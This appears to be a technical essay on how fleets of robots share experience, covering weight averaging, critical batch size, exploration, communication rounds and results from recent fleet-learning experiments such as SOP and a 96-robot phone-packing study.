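Simulation reduces the need for real practice, but engineers still need real data to build the simulator and check the results. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) says that robots have learned complex manipulation with "zero real-world training data", meaning that the policy didn't train directly on real data. The company's process still begins with recordings of the real robot, its surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task.

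A single task can require only a modest amount of real-world data. Guo and colleagues used 25 demonstrations and 100 real attempts per type of task. At 20 seconds each, the attempts would take about 33 minutes, plus resets. But their world model had already been trained on DROID, a collection of 76,000 robot trajectories that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to record. As with pretrained policies, this effort can be spread across many tasks or robots.

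Testing a policy on a real robot can take longer than developing it in simulation. If a policy has no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 100 attempts therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, or five hours at one minute each. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, or three weeks of nonstop testing on one robot. These must be new trials, because those used to tune the simulator or choose the policy would give too favourable a result.

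Simulated tests can reduce this work, but so far only slightly. The SureSim method uses pairs of real and simulated trials to estimate the simulator's bias, then corrects a much larger number of simulated results. *Physical AI* reports that SureSim needs 20 to 25% fewer real trials for an equally precise estimate. If the same saving applied to the 30,000 trials, one robot would still need more than two weeks.

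## How much faster can many copies learn than one, in theory?

A hundred robots could finish the 30,000-trial reliability test in five hours instead of three weeks, because no trial depends on another's result and the engineers only have to add up the failures at the end.

Learning is harder to divide because the copies have to merge what they learn into one policy, and they often can't choose a useful trial until they have seen the results of earlier ones. Depending on the problem, N copies may learn almost N times as fast as one, or barely faster.

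### Averaging weights

Copies can pool their experience by sending each other the changes in their weights:

1. All N copies start with the same weights θ.
2. Each copy practises and trains on its own for a while, and ends up with its own weights θᵢ.
3. Each copy sends its change, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
4. The shared weights become θ + η × (the average of all the Δᵢ), where η sets the size of the step, and every copy carries on from there.

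Federated averaging, a well-known version, was designed for phones and other devices whose data has to stay on the device. A later version, DiLoCo, trains language models across data centres that are far apart. The message contains one number per weight, so it is the same size after a month of practice as after a minute, and the camera recordings never leave the robot.

If N copies exchange changes after every update, they learn the same as one learner that uses N times as much data per update. Exchanging changes less often saves communication but lets the copies drift apart. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) explain that DiLoCo's results get worse as the number of copies grows and as they train longer between exchanges. In tests with up to 128 copies, a more careful way of combining the changes removed much of this decline.

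Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both networks do the same thing. Suppose a network's output is w₁ × w₂ × input. It returns its input unchanged with weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but the average of those weights is (0, 0), which always returns zero. Two robots that learn the same skill separately may likewise end up with weights that don't work when averaged.

Averaging the copies' weights is much more likely to work if they start from the same pretrained network, which the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as the most important condition. But the copies become less compatible as they train separately. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured how much performance drops on the straight line between the weights of two separately trained models. The drop grew with training time but stayed moderate because the training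 method allowed only restricted changes to the weights. A fleet could therefore probably average a day's learning, but two companies that each trained a policy from scratch could not expect to average theirs.

Averaging also dilutes what each copy has learned. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), which used two and four copies, the copies' changes were close to orthogonal for much of the training, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions. The average of 100 orthogonal changes of equal size is a tenth as long as each of them and contains a hundredth of any one copy's change. If a single robot discovers how to open a sticky drawer, plain averaging may almost erase the discovery. A larger η would restore some of it but also amplify the other copies' noise.

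### Sharing records and teaching

Copies can instead send recordings of their episodes to a shared store. A central learner trains on all of them and sends back a new policy. This protects rare discoveries, because the learner can train on the drawer episode as often as needed. It also works for robots whose weights are incompatible. But after long practice, camera recordings take up far more space than a set of weights, and the store grows with every robot. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration*, consider it infeasible to keep everything when there are many agents, so their method keeps only the latest episode from each.

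Records also become outdated as the policy changes. Suppose the policy that recorded an episode pulled the drawer sideways 10% of the time, and the current policy does so 40% of the time. Many reinforcement-learning methods correct for this by multiplying the record's influence by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 4 here. Such corrections become unreliable when the ratio is far from 1, so the methods usually limit them.

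*Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a limit on language models learning to solve maths problems. Each model was updated eight times on each batch of answers, so the data was slightly stale from the second update onwards. Once the probability of part of a good answer had risen by more than 28%, that part stopped influencing the update. Without the limit, training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 answers. The limit delayed the collapse by a factor of about two with small batches and four with large ones. Methods that train a critic can reuse old records more freely, because they estimate future reward from the action the current policy would take next, but their estimates are still poor for actions that no copy has tried.

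A third way to pool experience is to train one copy on another's outputs, which is called distillation. The teacher supplies the action it would take in each of many situations, and the student learns to reproduce these actions. Only the situations and actions have to be sent, and the two networks can have completely different designs. But the student inherits the teacher's mistakes, and it can drift like any policy that only imitates. DAgger's remedy is to have an expert label the situations the learner gets into. This is much more practical with a copy than with a human expert, because a copy can label millions of situations.

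With any of these methods, new learning can overwrite old. A policy that trains only on kitchen records for a week may get worse at warehouse work. In *Task Vector Descent*, Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one type of data at a time and found that longer stretches on one type made this problem worse. They then added only a fraction λ of each change Δ to the previous weights θ, giving θ + λΔ. Fractions between 0 and 1 often gave better average performance across all the types of data than keeping the whole change. Mixing old and new records in every batch also helps, but the learner must then store old records and deal with their staleness.

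### Taking back a copy that has changed

In his 2025 interview with Patel, Richard Sutton imagined an AI system that sends a copy of itself to the other side of the planet to learn something new. He asked whether the original could reabsorb the copy, or whether the copy would have changed too much. He thought a system of many copies reporting to a central one could be very powerful, but he worried about "corruption". He warned that "you can lose your mind this way", because whatever the original takes in could contain viruses or hidden goals.

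Research on merging gives some support to Sutton's first concern. Baumann and colleagues could merge a model with a copy that had been fine-tuned for a long time, but merging failed badly when the copy's extra training was on the scale of pretraining. The original could still learn from the records or outputs of a copy that has changed too much to be averaged with it.

Corruption can happen with any method of pooling, even without hidden goals. If a robot's camera slips sideways, its records link the wrong actions to what it sees, and every other copy may learn from them. A robot that learns alone isn't exposed to other robots' faults. Testing each merged policy before loading it onto all the robots can protect the fleet, but it makes every round longer. With 100 robots and one-minute trials, 300 tests take three minutes. The full 30,000 take five hours, and running them after each of 20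 rounds would add more than four days.

### How many copies can one update use?

Now suppose communication is perfect and every copy reports after every episode. Each update to the policy uses a batch of episodes to estimate the best direction to change the weights. The estimate from a single episode is very noisy, and averaging B independent episodes divides its variance by B. While the noise is large, doubling the batch allows a step that makes almost twice as much progress, but once the noise is small, a bigger batch adds little.

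McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, turned this into a formula. Under simplifying assumptions, the best possible progress from one update is

greatest possible progress / (1 + B_noise / B)

where B_noise measures how noisy the data is. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the estimate from a single example divided by the squared length of the true gradient (the direction and steepness of improvement). Over a whole training run, this leads to two relations:

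updates needed = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

examples needed = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

S_min is the number of updates needed with an unlimited batch, and E_min is the number of examples needed with a very small one. B_crit, the *critical batch size*, equals E_min / S_min and should be close to B_noise. A learner that uses this batch size needs twice the minimum number of both updates and examples.

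Suppose a skill has S_min = 1,000 and B_crit = 100 episodes, and each copy contributes a single one-minute episode to every update.

| Copies | Updates | Time | Total episodes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 70 days | 101,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 7.6 days | 110,000 | 9 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 33 hours | 200,000 | 51 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 18 hours | 1.1 million | 92 |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 17 hours | 10.1 million | 100 |

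Ten copies learn nearly ten times as fast as one and waste very little practice. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 only halves the time and uses about 50 times as many episodes. No number of copies can finish in less than 1,000 minutes, or 16.7 hours, because the updates must happen one after another.

This floor is the R × d of the earlier inequality, which took the larger of the floor and the practice time. In the batch-size model the two add up:

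time = R × d + E / N

Here E is 100,000 minutes of practice and R × d is 1,000 minutes. With 100 copies the two parts are equal, so the group needs twice as long as the inequality alone would suggest.

### How large is the critical batch size?

The critical batch sizes that McCandlish and colleagues report range from 20, for a small network that compresses images, to more than 10 million, for the five-against-five version of the video game Dota 2. These sizes count images, pieces of text or moments of play, and the moments within one robot episode are much alike, so the sizes can't be read as numbers of robots.

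Two patterns in their results are encouraging for large fleets. Harder tasks tended to have larger critical batch sizes, so learning hard skills should benefit from more copies. The critical batch size also typically grew tenfold or more during training. At first, a few copies are enough because almost every episode reveals the same obvious errors. Later errors are subtler, and it takes more data to see which change would help. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), the critical batch size of language models likewise grew with the amount of training data, but hardly at all with model size.

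Some newer experiments study reinforcement learning in language models, which resembles a robot's practice because the model has to generate its own attempts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, used batches of 64 to 4,096 maths problems, with eight answers to each. Models learned about equally well per answer with batches of up to 1,024 problems, but not with batches of 2,048 or 4,096. A sixteenfold increase in parallel attempts therefore barely reduced how much the model learned from each one. This required increasing the size of the learning steps along with the batch. When the researchers doubled the batch without doing so, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same level.

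The critical batch size also depends on how the learner trains. In the *Two Clocks* experiments, it fell from about 9,000 answers to 2,000 as the step size rose tenfold. Engineers would therefore need to measure it for their own set-up. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) describes a way to do this with a small amount of extra training and without the strong assumptions behind the noise formula.

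### Where the batch-size model breaks down

The model overstates how long a lone robot needs to learn, because it assumes the learner uses each episode for one update and then throws it away. Smith and colleagues' walking robot made 20 critic updates for every new step of experience. Reusing data like this could cut the 70 days considerably. It would probably help a large group less, since the group already has plenty of data for each update.

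The formula also assumes that every episode gives at least a little information about how to improve. If every attempt misses the socket and scores 0, the average of 10,000 attempts is still zero. When successes are rare, more copies help by reaching the first one sooner. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds by luck, a lone robot needs 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once, while 1,000 robots have a 63% chance of at least one success in the first minute.

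Other assumptions matter for robots. The examples should be independent, but ten robots in identical kitchens may produce much the same data. The examples should also come from a fixed source, whereas a policy's experience changes as it learns. And if every update must wait for all the copies, one stuck robot holds up the rest. McCandlish and colleagues also assumed well-chosen step sizes and a simple, locally quadratic relation between weights and performance. The formula nevertheless fitted most of their training runs well, and generally fitted reinforcement learning on seven Atari games, although those results were noisier.

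### Choosing among uncertain options

Some learning problems don't involve a long training run. For example, a group of robots might only have to find the best of 1,000 gripper settings, each with an unknown probability of success. Theorists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with different odds.

In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013) worked out how fast k cooperating learners can find the best of several options, or one within ε of the best, by trying them. If the learners communicate only once, at the end, they can be about √k times as fast as one learner, and in general no method can do much better. If they communicate about log₂(1/ε) times, they can be about k times as fast. These results leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

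The number of rounds depends on the accuracy, not the number of learners. With ε = 0.01, the method needs at most eight rounds, whether there are ten learners or 10,000.

With a single round of communication, 10,000 learners could choose among the 1,000 settings like this:

1. Each learner receives 60 settings at random and spends half its trials looking for the best of them.
2. It spends the other half testing its favourite again.
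3. It reports its favourite and how often that setting succeeded.
4. The group ignores every setting with 100 votes or fewer, and picks the one with the highest success rate among the rest.

About 600 learners receive the best setting, and with enough trials at least 200 of them should vote for it. The basic method picks the best setting at least two-thirds of the time, and repeating it makes the result more reliable.

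A difficult case explains why the speedup is only √k. Suppose that two of n settings succeed about half the time, that the rest never work, and that it takes about n trials to tell which of the two is better. One learner needs about n trials to find the two good settings and about n more to compare them. Now give k learners m trials each and don't let them talk until the end. Each has a chance of roughly m/n of coming across a good setting, and can then spend at most m trials on it. The whole group therefore spends about

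k × (m/n) × m

trials on the good settings. This has to be at least n, so m has to be at least n/√k. With 10,000 settings and 100 learners, each needs about 1,000 trials, when a perfect division of labour would need about 100. A single early message about which two settings work would let all 100 learners share the comparison.

In the faster method, all learners test the remaining options equally, exchange messages to pool their results, discard the options that are clearly worse than the current best, and repeat with a stricter standard.

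Hillel and colleagues could not say whether a second round of communication would improve on √k. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed that it does when the learners have a fixed amount of time. If K learners communicate c times, the speedup is about K^(c/(c+1)), again without logarithmic factors. For 10,000 learners this gives:

| Times they communicate | Approximate speedup |
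|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 3,981 |

They also proved that a nearly full speedup requires a number of rounds that grows almost as fast as the logarithm of K, which is about nine for a group of 10,000. A few rounds are enough for this kind of problem because a learner can test any setting at any time, without first solving another part of the problem.

### Why copies must explore differently

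In most robot tasks, an action also determines which situation comes next. *Concurrent reinforcement learning* is the study of agents that learn such a task side by side and share their data. Guo and Brunskill (2015) proved in *Concurrent PAC RL* that, under mild conditions, sharing data can reduce the experience each agent needs in proportion to the number of agents. *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) also found a roughly proportional gain in a small test with two to ten simulated pole-balancing agents.

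Chen and colleagues measured regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. They proved that, under their method, an upper limit on each agent's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, so the limit for each agent in a group of 100 is a tenth of a lone agent's. This is consistent with a hundredfold speedup, because a lone agent needs about 100 times as many episodes to cut its average loss per episode to a tenth.

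Copies with the same weights and the same data can easily all do the same thing, which wastes the extra copies. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) gives an example in which each agent chooses one of several long corridors and finds out its reward only at the end. A common exploration rule sends an agent wherever the uncertainty is greatest. Because all the agents apply this rule to the same data, 1,000 of them walk down the same corridor and learn nothing about the other corridors.

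Random choices solve this problem, but an agent that makes a new one at every step may walk halfway down a corridor and then turn round. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy conclude that agents need to differ from one another, stick to their plans, and still respond to new data. In their solution, called seed sampling, each agent draws a random number at the start and keeps it. The number determines how the agent guesses what the group doesn't yet know, so one agent expects a reward on the left and another on the right. As data comes in, there is less to guess and the agents come to agree.

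A follow-up, *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), compared seed sampling with three methods that each lacked one of the properties. The agents had to balance a pole on a cart. With enough agents, seed sampling reached a high score within 20 seconds of learning. As agents were added, the other methods improved much more slowly or not at all.

Some of the necessary variety arises by chance. In *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025), running more simulated environments at once exposed the learner to a wider range of situations, even when the total amount of data stayed the same. But *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that scaling a method like PPO to tens of thousands of environments brings diminishing returns, because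 a single policy keeps producing similar attempts. The analysis in *Enhancing Diversity in Parallel Agents* (2025) suggests that agents that deliberately spread out can not only save time but also cover the same ground with less total experience.

### A procedure with 50 steps

Even copies that explore perfectly have to wait if each discovery depends on the one before. Suppose a robot has to work out a 50-step procedure with 10 choices at each step, only one of which is right. Each trial takes a day and shows how many steps went right before the first mistake.

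A lone learner can work through the 50 steps in order, testing the 10 choices for each step one by one, which takes at most 50 × 10 = 500 days. Ten copies can test all the choices for one step on the same day, so they need 50 days. In a day, a hundred copies can test every combination of choices for the next two steps, and 1,000 copies can test every combination for the next three.

| Copies | Steps settled per day | Days needed | Speedup |
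|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least one every 10 days | up to 500 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 25 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 17 | 29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 9 | 56 |

Beyond ten copies, looking one more step ahead takes ten times as many copies, and finishing in a single day would take 10⁵⁰. The speedups in the table also overstate the typical gain, because they compare the groups with an unlucky lone learner. On average, a lone learner would find the right choice after 5.5 tries and finish in 275 days, which cuts every speedup by almost half.

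*Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar limit for a broad class of problems. Suppose a task has H steps and a complexity measured by a number d, and the learner runs N trials in each round. In the worst case, each round extends what the learner knows by only about log_d(N × H) steps. The number of rounds therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the task, unless N is extremely large.

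They also proved that if the learner can run only one fixed policy in each round, with no variation between trials, the number of rounds can grow with d × H. Likewise, in the 50-step procedure, 1,000 copies that all made the same choices each day would need up to 500 days, the same as one learner.

These are worst cases, and the floor depends heavily on how the robot can practise. If someone could set up the situation after step 29, a copy could test step 30 without knowing how to get there. The 500 tests would then be independent, and 500 copies could finish them in one day. A simulator can often start an episode partway through, and a person can sometimes set this up for a real robot. A demonstration of the whole procedure would make the search unnecessary.

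General knowledge also helps. If it narrowed the 10 choices at each step to two, a lone learner would learn five times faster, needing at most 100 days, and 1,024 copies could look ten steps ahead and finish in five days. A large group would also be more useful than before, because looking one step further ahead would require only twice as many copies.

### The point at which extra copies stop paying

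A rough rule covers the examples with numbers of rounds. Extra copies lose most of their value once their number exceeds

total practice needed by one learner / (number of rounds × length of a round)

This is 100 copies for the skill that needs 1,000 hours of practice in 20 half-hour rounds, and also for the batch-size example. It is only 500 / 50 = 10 for the 50-step procedure.

Well below that number, learning can speed up almost in proportion to the number of copies. This requires the copies to try different things, share their results before they drift too far apart, and keep out faulty data. Their bodies and tasks must also be similar enough for one copy's experience to be useful to another. Above that number, more copies mostly repeat what the group has already learned or test combinations that are very unlikely to be right. The group can then lower the floor only by shortening its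 rounds or eliminating some of them, for example by starting trials halfway through.

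## What have experiments with fleets of robots found?

In the best-documented test on real robots, four robots that pooled their experience learned 2.4 times as fast as one, well short of the nearly fourfold speedup that theory allows for a group that small. Fleets of up to 96 robots have reached much higher success rates than small fleets, but they also collected far more experience, and no experiment has separated the effect of fleet size from the effect of the extra experience.

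### Google's robot arms

Google ran the best-known early experiments. In 2016, Sergey Levine and his colleagues there used between six and 14 robot arms to pick objects out of bins, and collected more than 800,000 attempts in two months. They trained a neural network on this data to predict whether a movement would end in a successful grasp. In another Google project that year, two arms that pooled their experience learned to open a door in about 2.5 hours, clearly faster than one arm alone.

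QT-Opt (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a grasping policy on 580,000 attempts by seven robot arms. The policy succeeded in 96% of its grasps on objects it had not been trained on. The arms practised for about 800 robot-hours over four months, about 4% of the roughly 20,000 robot-hours they would have produced by running day and night. MT-Opt (2021) used 9,600 robot-hours, also from seven arms, to train one policy for 12 tasks.

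These projects showed that robots can pool experience on a large scale, but they provided little evidence about how learning speed depends on the number of robots. Interconnects' *Remote robotic-data farms*, a post from around that time, notes that nearly all reinforcement learning research assumed a single learner.

### Fleets that start from a pretrained model

Google's robot arms learned largely from scratch, whereas the fleets of 2025 and 2026 start from vision-language-action models that can already do part of the task, and practise to become reliable. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reinforcement learning from robots at work has only recently become practical at scale.

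The survey's example is RECAP, which Physical Intelligence introduced in *π*0.6* (2025). RECAP trains on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human corrections together. To tell the good actions in this data from the bad ones, it trains a second network to estimate each action's *advantage*, or how much better the action turned out than expected.

Suppose the robot loses one point per step, and the second network predicts that finishing a half-folded towel will take 300 more steps. The robot then makes a movement that takes 30 steps, after which the network predicts 250 more. The total is 280 steps instead of 300, so the movement has an advantage of 20. RECAP labels actions as good or bad by their advantage, and the policy learns to produce either kind, depending on the label it receives. During deployment, the policy always receives the "good" label.

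Trained with RECAP, Physical Intelligence's model folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But RECAP normally works in a slow cycle of collecting data, training and deploying the new policy. Until the next version arrives, the robots keep making mistakes that already appear in the data.

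### One, two and four robots

*SOP* (2026), a January paper from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, speeds up this cycle. Each robot uploads an episode as soon as it ends, and a central computer trains continuously on a mixture of new episodes and old demonstrations. The robots download the new weights within seconds or tens of seconds, but switch to the new policy only between episodes. SOP can use RECAP or human-gated DAgger, in which a person takes over from a robot that is about to fail.

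In the main experiment, ten two-armed robots running one shared policy practised for three hours with human corrections. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. The policy then succeeded in 94% of grocery trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials. Corrected practice also raised success far more per hour than extra demonstrations did. For a model with less pretraining, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice under SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

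SOP also compared fleets of one, two and four robots on the grocery tasks. The third column below shows the time multiplied by the number of robots.

| Robots | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes used | Success after 180 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173.6 | 174 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 126.5 | 253 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 71.7 | 287 | 92.5% |

The speedup was less than linear, although the paper calls it approximately linear. Four robots learning at exactly four times the speed of one would have needed 43 minutes, but these took 72. Together they used 65% more robot time than the lone robot to reach the same level.

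Part of the reason may be that all three fleets apparently trained on the same four graphics processors, so the learner could go over each episode more often when a single robot was collecting data.

Three measurements are too few to fit a curve confidently. The batch-size model gave the learning time as R × d + E / N. When fitted to the times for one and four robots, it predicts 106 minutes for two robots, but they took 127. The single robot's time is also uncertain, because its success rate after three hours was only half a percentage point above the target, so a slightly different run could have missed the target or reached it much sooner.

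### Ninety-six robots packing phones

The largest test so far is the October 2026 study *Learning from Fleet Experience*, by Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI. People had supplied demonstrations and corrections to train a starting policy for each of five tasks. After that, they gave no further help with the movements, and the fleet learned by imitating its own successes:

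1. The robots attempt the task, and an operator marks each episode as a success or a failure.
2. From each failed episode, the system takes about three seconds of images and joint positions shortly before the end.
3. It searches the stored successes for the ten stretches that look most similar.
4. It adds a second on either side of each stretch and makes the policy train on these parts more often.

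For example, if the lid of the phone box keeps toppling over, training concentrates on episodes where a robot got the lid on. The policy never imitates a failed action, and the system doesn't need a critic.

The choice of successes mattered a great deal. On the phone-packing task, in which a robot puts a phone and its accessories into a box and closes it, 16 robots reached 86.7% with this method. When the policy trained on successes picked at random, it fell from 79.2% to 64.2%, which shows that repeating what has worked before can make a policy worse.

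The study compared fleets of different sizes, and each robot practised for the same length of time regardless of fleet size. Every success rate comes from 120 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
| Folding clothes | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
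| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

At intermediate fleet sizes, the success rate for phone packing was 70.8% with eight robots, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32 and 95.0% with 64. The policy from 64 robots failed six times in 120 trials and the one from 96 robots failed twice. That difference could be due to chance, but the overall trend is much too strong to be. For comparison, six people who packed phones by remote control succeeded 75% of the time.

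On all five tasks, the smallest fleet's final policy performed worse than its starting policy. The difference was only two or three trials on the flower and clothes tasks, but it was large on the two phone tasks. The study suggests that a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to cover all the ways the policy fails.

The limit on stored successes may have made this worse. The system kept 350,000 frames of successes for every four robots, or about 100 phone-packing episodes. Four robots could learn only from their latest 100 or so successes, while 96 robots could learn from about 2,400. A small fleet with a larger store might have done better.

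### Where human corrections stopped helping

The same study measured how the success rate of human-gated DAgger, which produced the starting policies, changed with fleet size. On phone packing, it rose from 32.5% with four robots to 65.0% with eight, but only to 67.5% with 16. On phone charging, it was 59.2% with both four and eight robots. On stool assembly, it fell from 80.0% with eight robots to 63.3% with 16.

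People's limited attention is one possible explanation. An operator watching more robots will notice some mistakes too late, and different operators may correct the same mistake in different ways. But the ten robots in the SOP experiment did very well with human corrections, so ten or 16 robots can't be a general limit.

With a single robot, human-gated DAgger lowered success on the harder tasks, from 63.3% to 1.7% on stool assembly and from 15.8% to 0.8% on phone charging. These drops are limited evidence against learning alone, because all the tests took place on two robots that had supplied no training data. The policy may have fitted the lighting, camera angles and operator at the one training station, and it might have worked much better there. The study didn't test whether a robot that learns alone can succeed with its own body and in its own surroundings, which is all it has to do.

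A fleet's owner wants to load the policy onto robots that have never practised, so it should be judged by tests on such robots. The final phone-packing policy succeeded in 59 of 60 trials on each of the two test robots.

### How often should the robots get a new policy?

If later trials depend on earlier results, a fleet that uses its results sooner should learn more. The 96-robot study tested this with 16 robots packing phones. Success was 75.0% when the robots received a new policy every 100 training steps, 86.7% when they received one every 500 steps, and 80.0% when they received one every 1,500.

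With a long interval, the robots practise with an outdated policy and mostly produce data about mistakes that training has already corrected. They may not gather enough experience with each version of the policy if the interval is very short. The drop at 1,500 steps is eight trials in 120 and could be chance. The drop at 100 steps is 14 trials and less likely to be chance, though repeating the training might also give a different result.

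This is modest evidence that rounds matter, and it gives a rough idea of their length. If a run used all 10,000 steps of its training schedule in seven to eight hours, 500 steps took about 22 minutes, and the robots went through about 20 versions in a day. One attempt at packing a phone takes about four minutes, including the pause before the next. If 20 versions were necessary and each had to complete at least one attempt, even an enormous fleet would need about 80 minutes.

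Other fleets have done well with much more frequent updates. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sent a new policy to 16 robots every 50 training steps. The robots restocked groceries, made tea, juice and cocktails, and packed shoes. Over four hours they collected about 60 robot-hours of experience, and their shared policy's average score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. RECAP and human-gated DAgger each reached 0.85 with the same time budget. The best interval between updates probably depends on the method, because Wang and colleagues' policy learns from every attempt, including failures, while the phone-packing policy needs enough successes to imitate.

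On the four long tasks, evaluators scored each step separately and gave half a point for a step with a small flaw or one retry, so the score of 0.95 is not quite a success rate. A robot can score well on making tea even if it rarely makes it without a mistake.

Wang and colleagues' method also addresses the risk that a rare discovery gets lost when a fleet's results are averaged. Their critic predicts a range of possible outcomes for a situation instead of a single average. If most robots fail with the cocktail shaker but one has found a reliable grip, the critic still represents that success as a separate, better outcome. The method scored 0.91 on the long tasks, compared with 0.78 when it used an ordinary critic that predicts one number.

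### Faults, resets and labels

One day of phone packing with the 96 robots ran from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour off for lunch. That leaves 6.88 hours of operation:

96 × 6.88 ≈ 660 robot-hours

A single robot would have to run nonstop for about four weeks to match this. But on average only 65 of the 96 robots were moving at once, so the fleet gathered about 65 hours of practice per hour, or about 450 hours over the day.

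A fault affected at least one robot every 22 minutes on average. Most of the 30 faults began with computers or the network, for example when a machine ran out of memory, and nine began with hardware such as joints and batteries. The robots lost only 1.3% of their time to these faults, because the system restarted the affected robots while the others continued. According to the study's calculations, if the whole fleet had to stop for five minutes after every fault, 96 robots would lose about 19% of their time and 1,024 robots would lose 71%.

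Making the robots wait for one another would have slowed the fleet far more. The study replayed the day's record under a rule that every robot must finish an episode before any robot starts the next. The fleet would have collected a third as many episodes, because each round would have lasted as long as its slowest robot took. Even without the unusually long pauses, it would have lost 22% of its episodes. Fleets can avoid this loss by letting robots work at their own pace, though some robots will then run a slightly older policy.

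Human labour remains the larger expense. The robots completed 9,834 episodes that day, and an operator had to label each one and reset the scene. The fleet finished about 24 episodes a minute while 31 robots stood idle, so each pause averaged about 1.3 minutes. If each pause kept one person busy throughout, the fleet needed about 30 people, or one for every three robots, and doubling the fleet would require twice as many.

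Some methods might need far fewer people. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a person spent helping one robot, then estimated that an operator helping ten would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. This estimate did not come from a test with ten robots, and several could need help at the same moment.

### How well does experience carry over between bodies?

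SOP, Wang and colleagues, and the 96-robot study each used a single model of robot from AgiBot, so their results come from nearly ideal conditions for sharing experience. AgiBot also took part in all three projects and has an interest in showing that more robots are better.

Even robots of the same model differ. In the 96-robot study, a phone-charging policy that eight robots had learned with human corrections succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on one test robot and 28 of 60 on the other. After the fleet of 16 had practised on its own, the final policy succeeded in 58 and 59 of 60 trials. A policy can apparently learn from many robots' experience to cope with small differences in cameras, joints and calibration.

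Experience is harder to share between robots that differ more. Levine and his colleagues extended their grasping work with eight arms from another manufacturer, which made 900,000 more attempts, and found that combining the data from both kinds of arm made grasping more reliable. Both kinds had simple grippers and did the same task, so the second could reuse much of what the first had learned.

The Open X-Embodiment project (2023) tried this on a much larger scale, pooling over a million recorded robot trajectories from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions. A model trained on the pooled data had an average success rate 50% higher than the methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. This gain came in laboratories with little data. Where a laboratory already had a large dataset, the same model did no better than one trained on that dataset alone, and only a much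 larger model benefited from the pooled data.

One test in that project comes close to showing that a skill can transfer between robot bodies. Google's robot tried tasks that appeared in the recordings of a different, smaller arm but not in its own. A model trained on Google's robot data succeeded 27.3% of the time, while a model trained on the mixture succeeded 75.8% of the time. When the researchers left the smaller arm's recordings out of the mixture, success fell to 42.8%, so much of the improvement came from those recordings.

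In 2024 the CrossFormer project trained one network on 900,000 trajectories from 20 kinds of robot, including arms, wheeled and four-legged robots, and drones. The network performed about as well as policies trained for each robot separately, but tests showed no significant benefit from the other robots' data. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could use a humanoid to do some tasks it had learned only from a two-armed desktop robot, and vice versa. Transfer seems to work best between robots that hold and move objects in similar ways.

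All of these models learned from recordings. Pooling live practice across robots with different bodies would be harder, because each robot makes its own mistakes and a correction for one may not help another. The 96-robot study leaves mixed fleets to future work.

### Many robots for a day or one robot for months?

Each robot in the 96-robot study practised for the same amount of time whatever the fleet size, so 96 robots gathered about six times as much experience as 16. The larger fleet's higher success rate may come from the amount of experience, its variety, or both. Sixteen robots practising for six days might have done just as well, in which case a larger fleet only saves time. But if variety matters in its own right, a small fleet might never catch up.

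One robot in the study learned alone, but with a different method, RLT, which adjusts the movements that a large model proposes. It trained for about 40 episodes, and a person was in control for about 40% of the practice. Its success rate on phone packing rose from 79.2% to 85.0%, close to the 86.7% that 16 robots reached with probably more than 1,500 episodes. The lone robot had much more human help per episode, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of fleet size, but it does show that a better source of information can replace a lot of practice.

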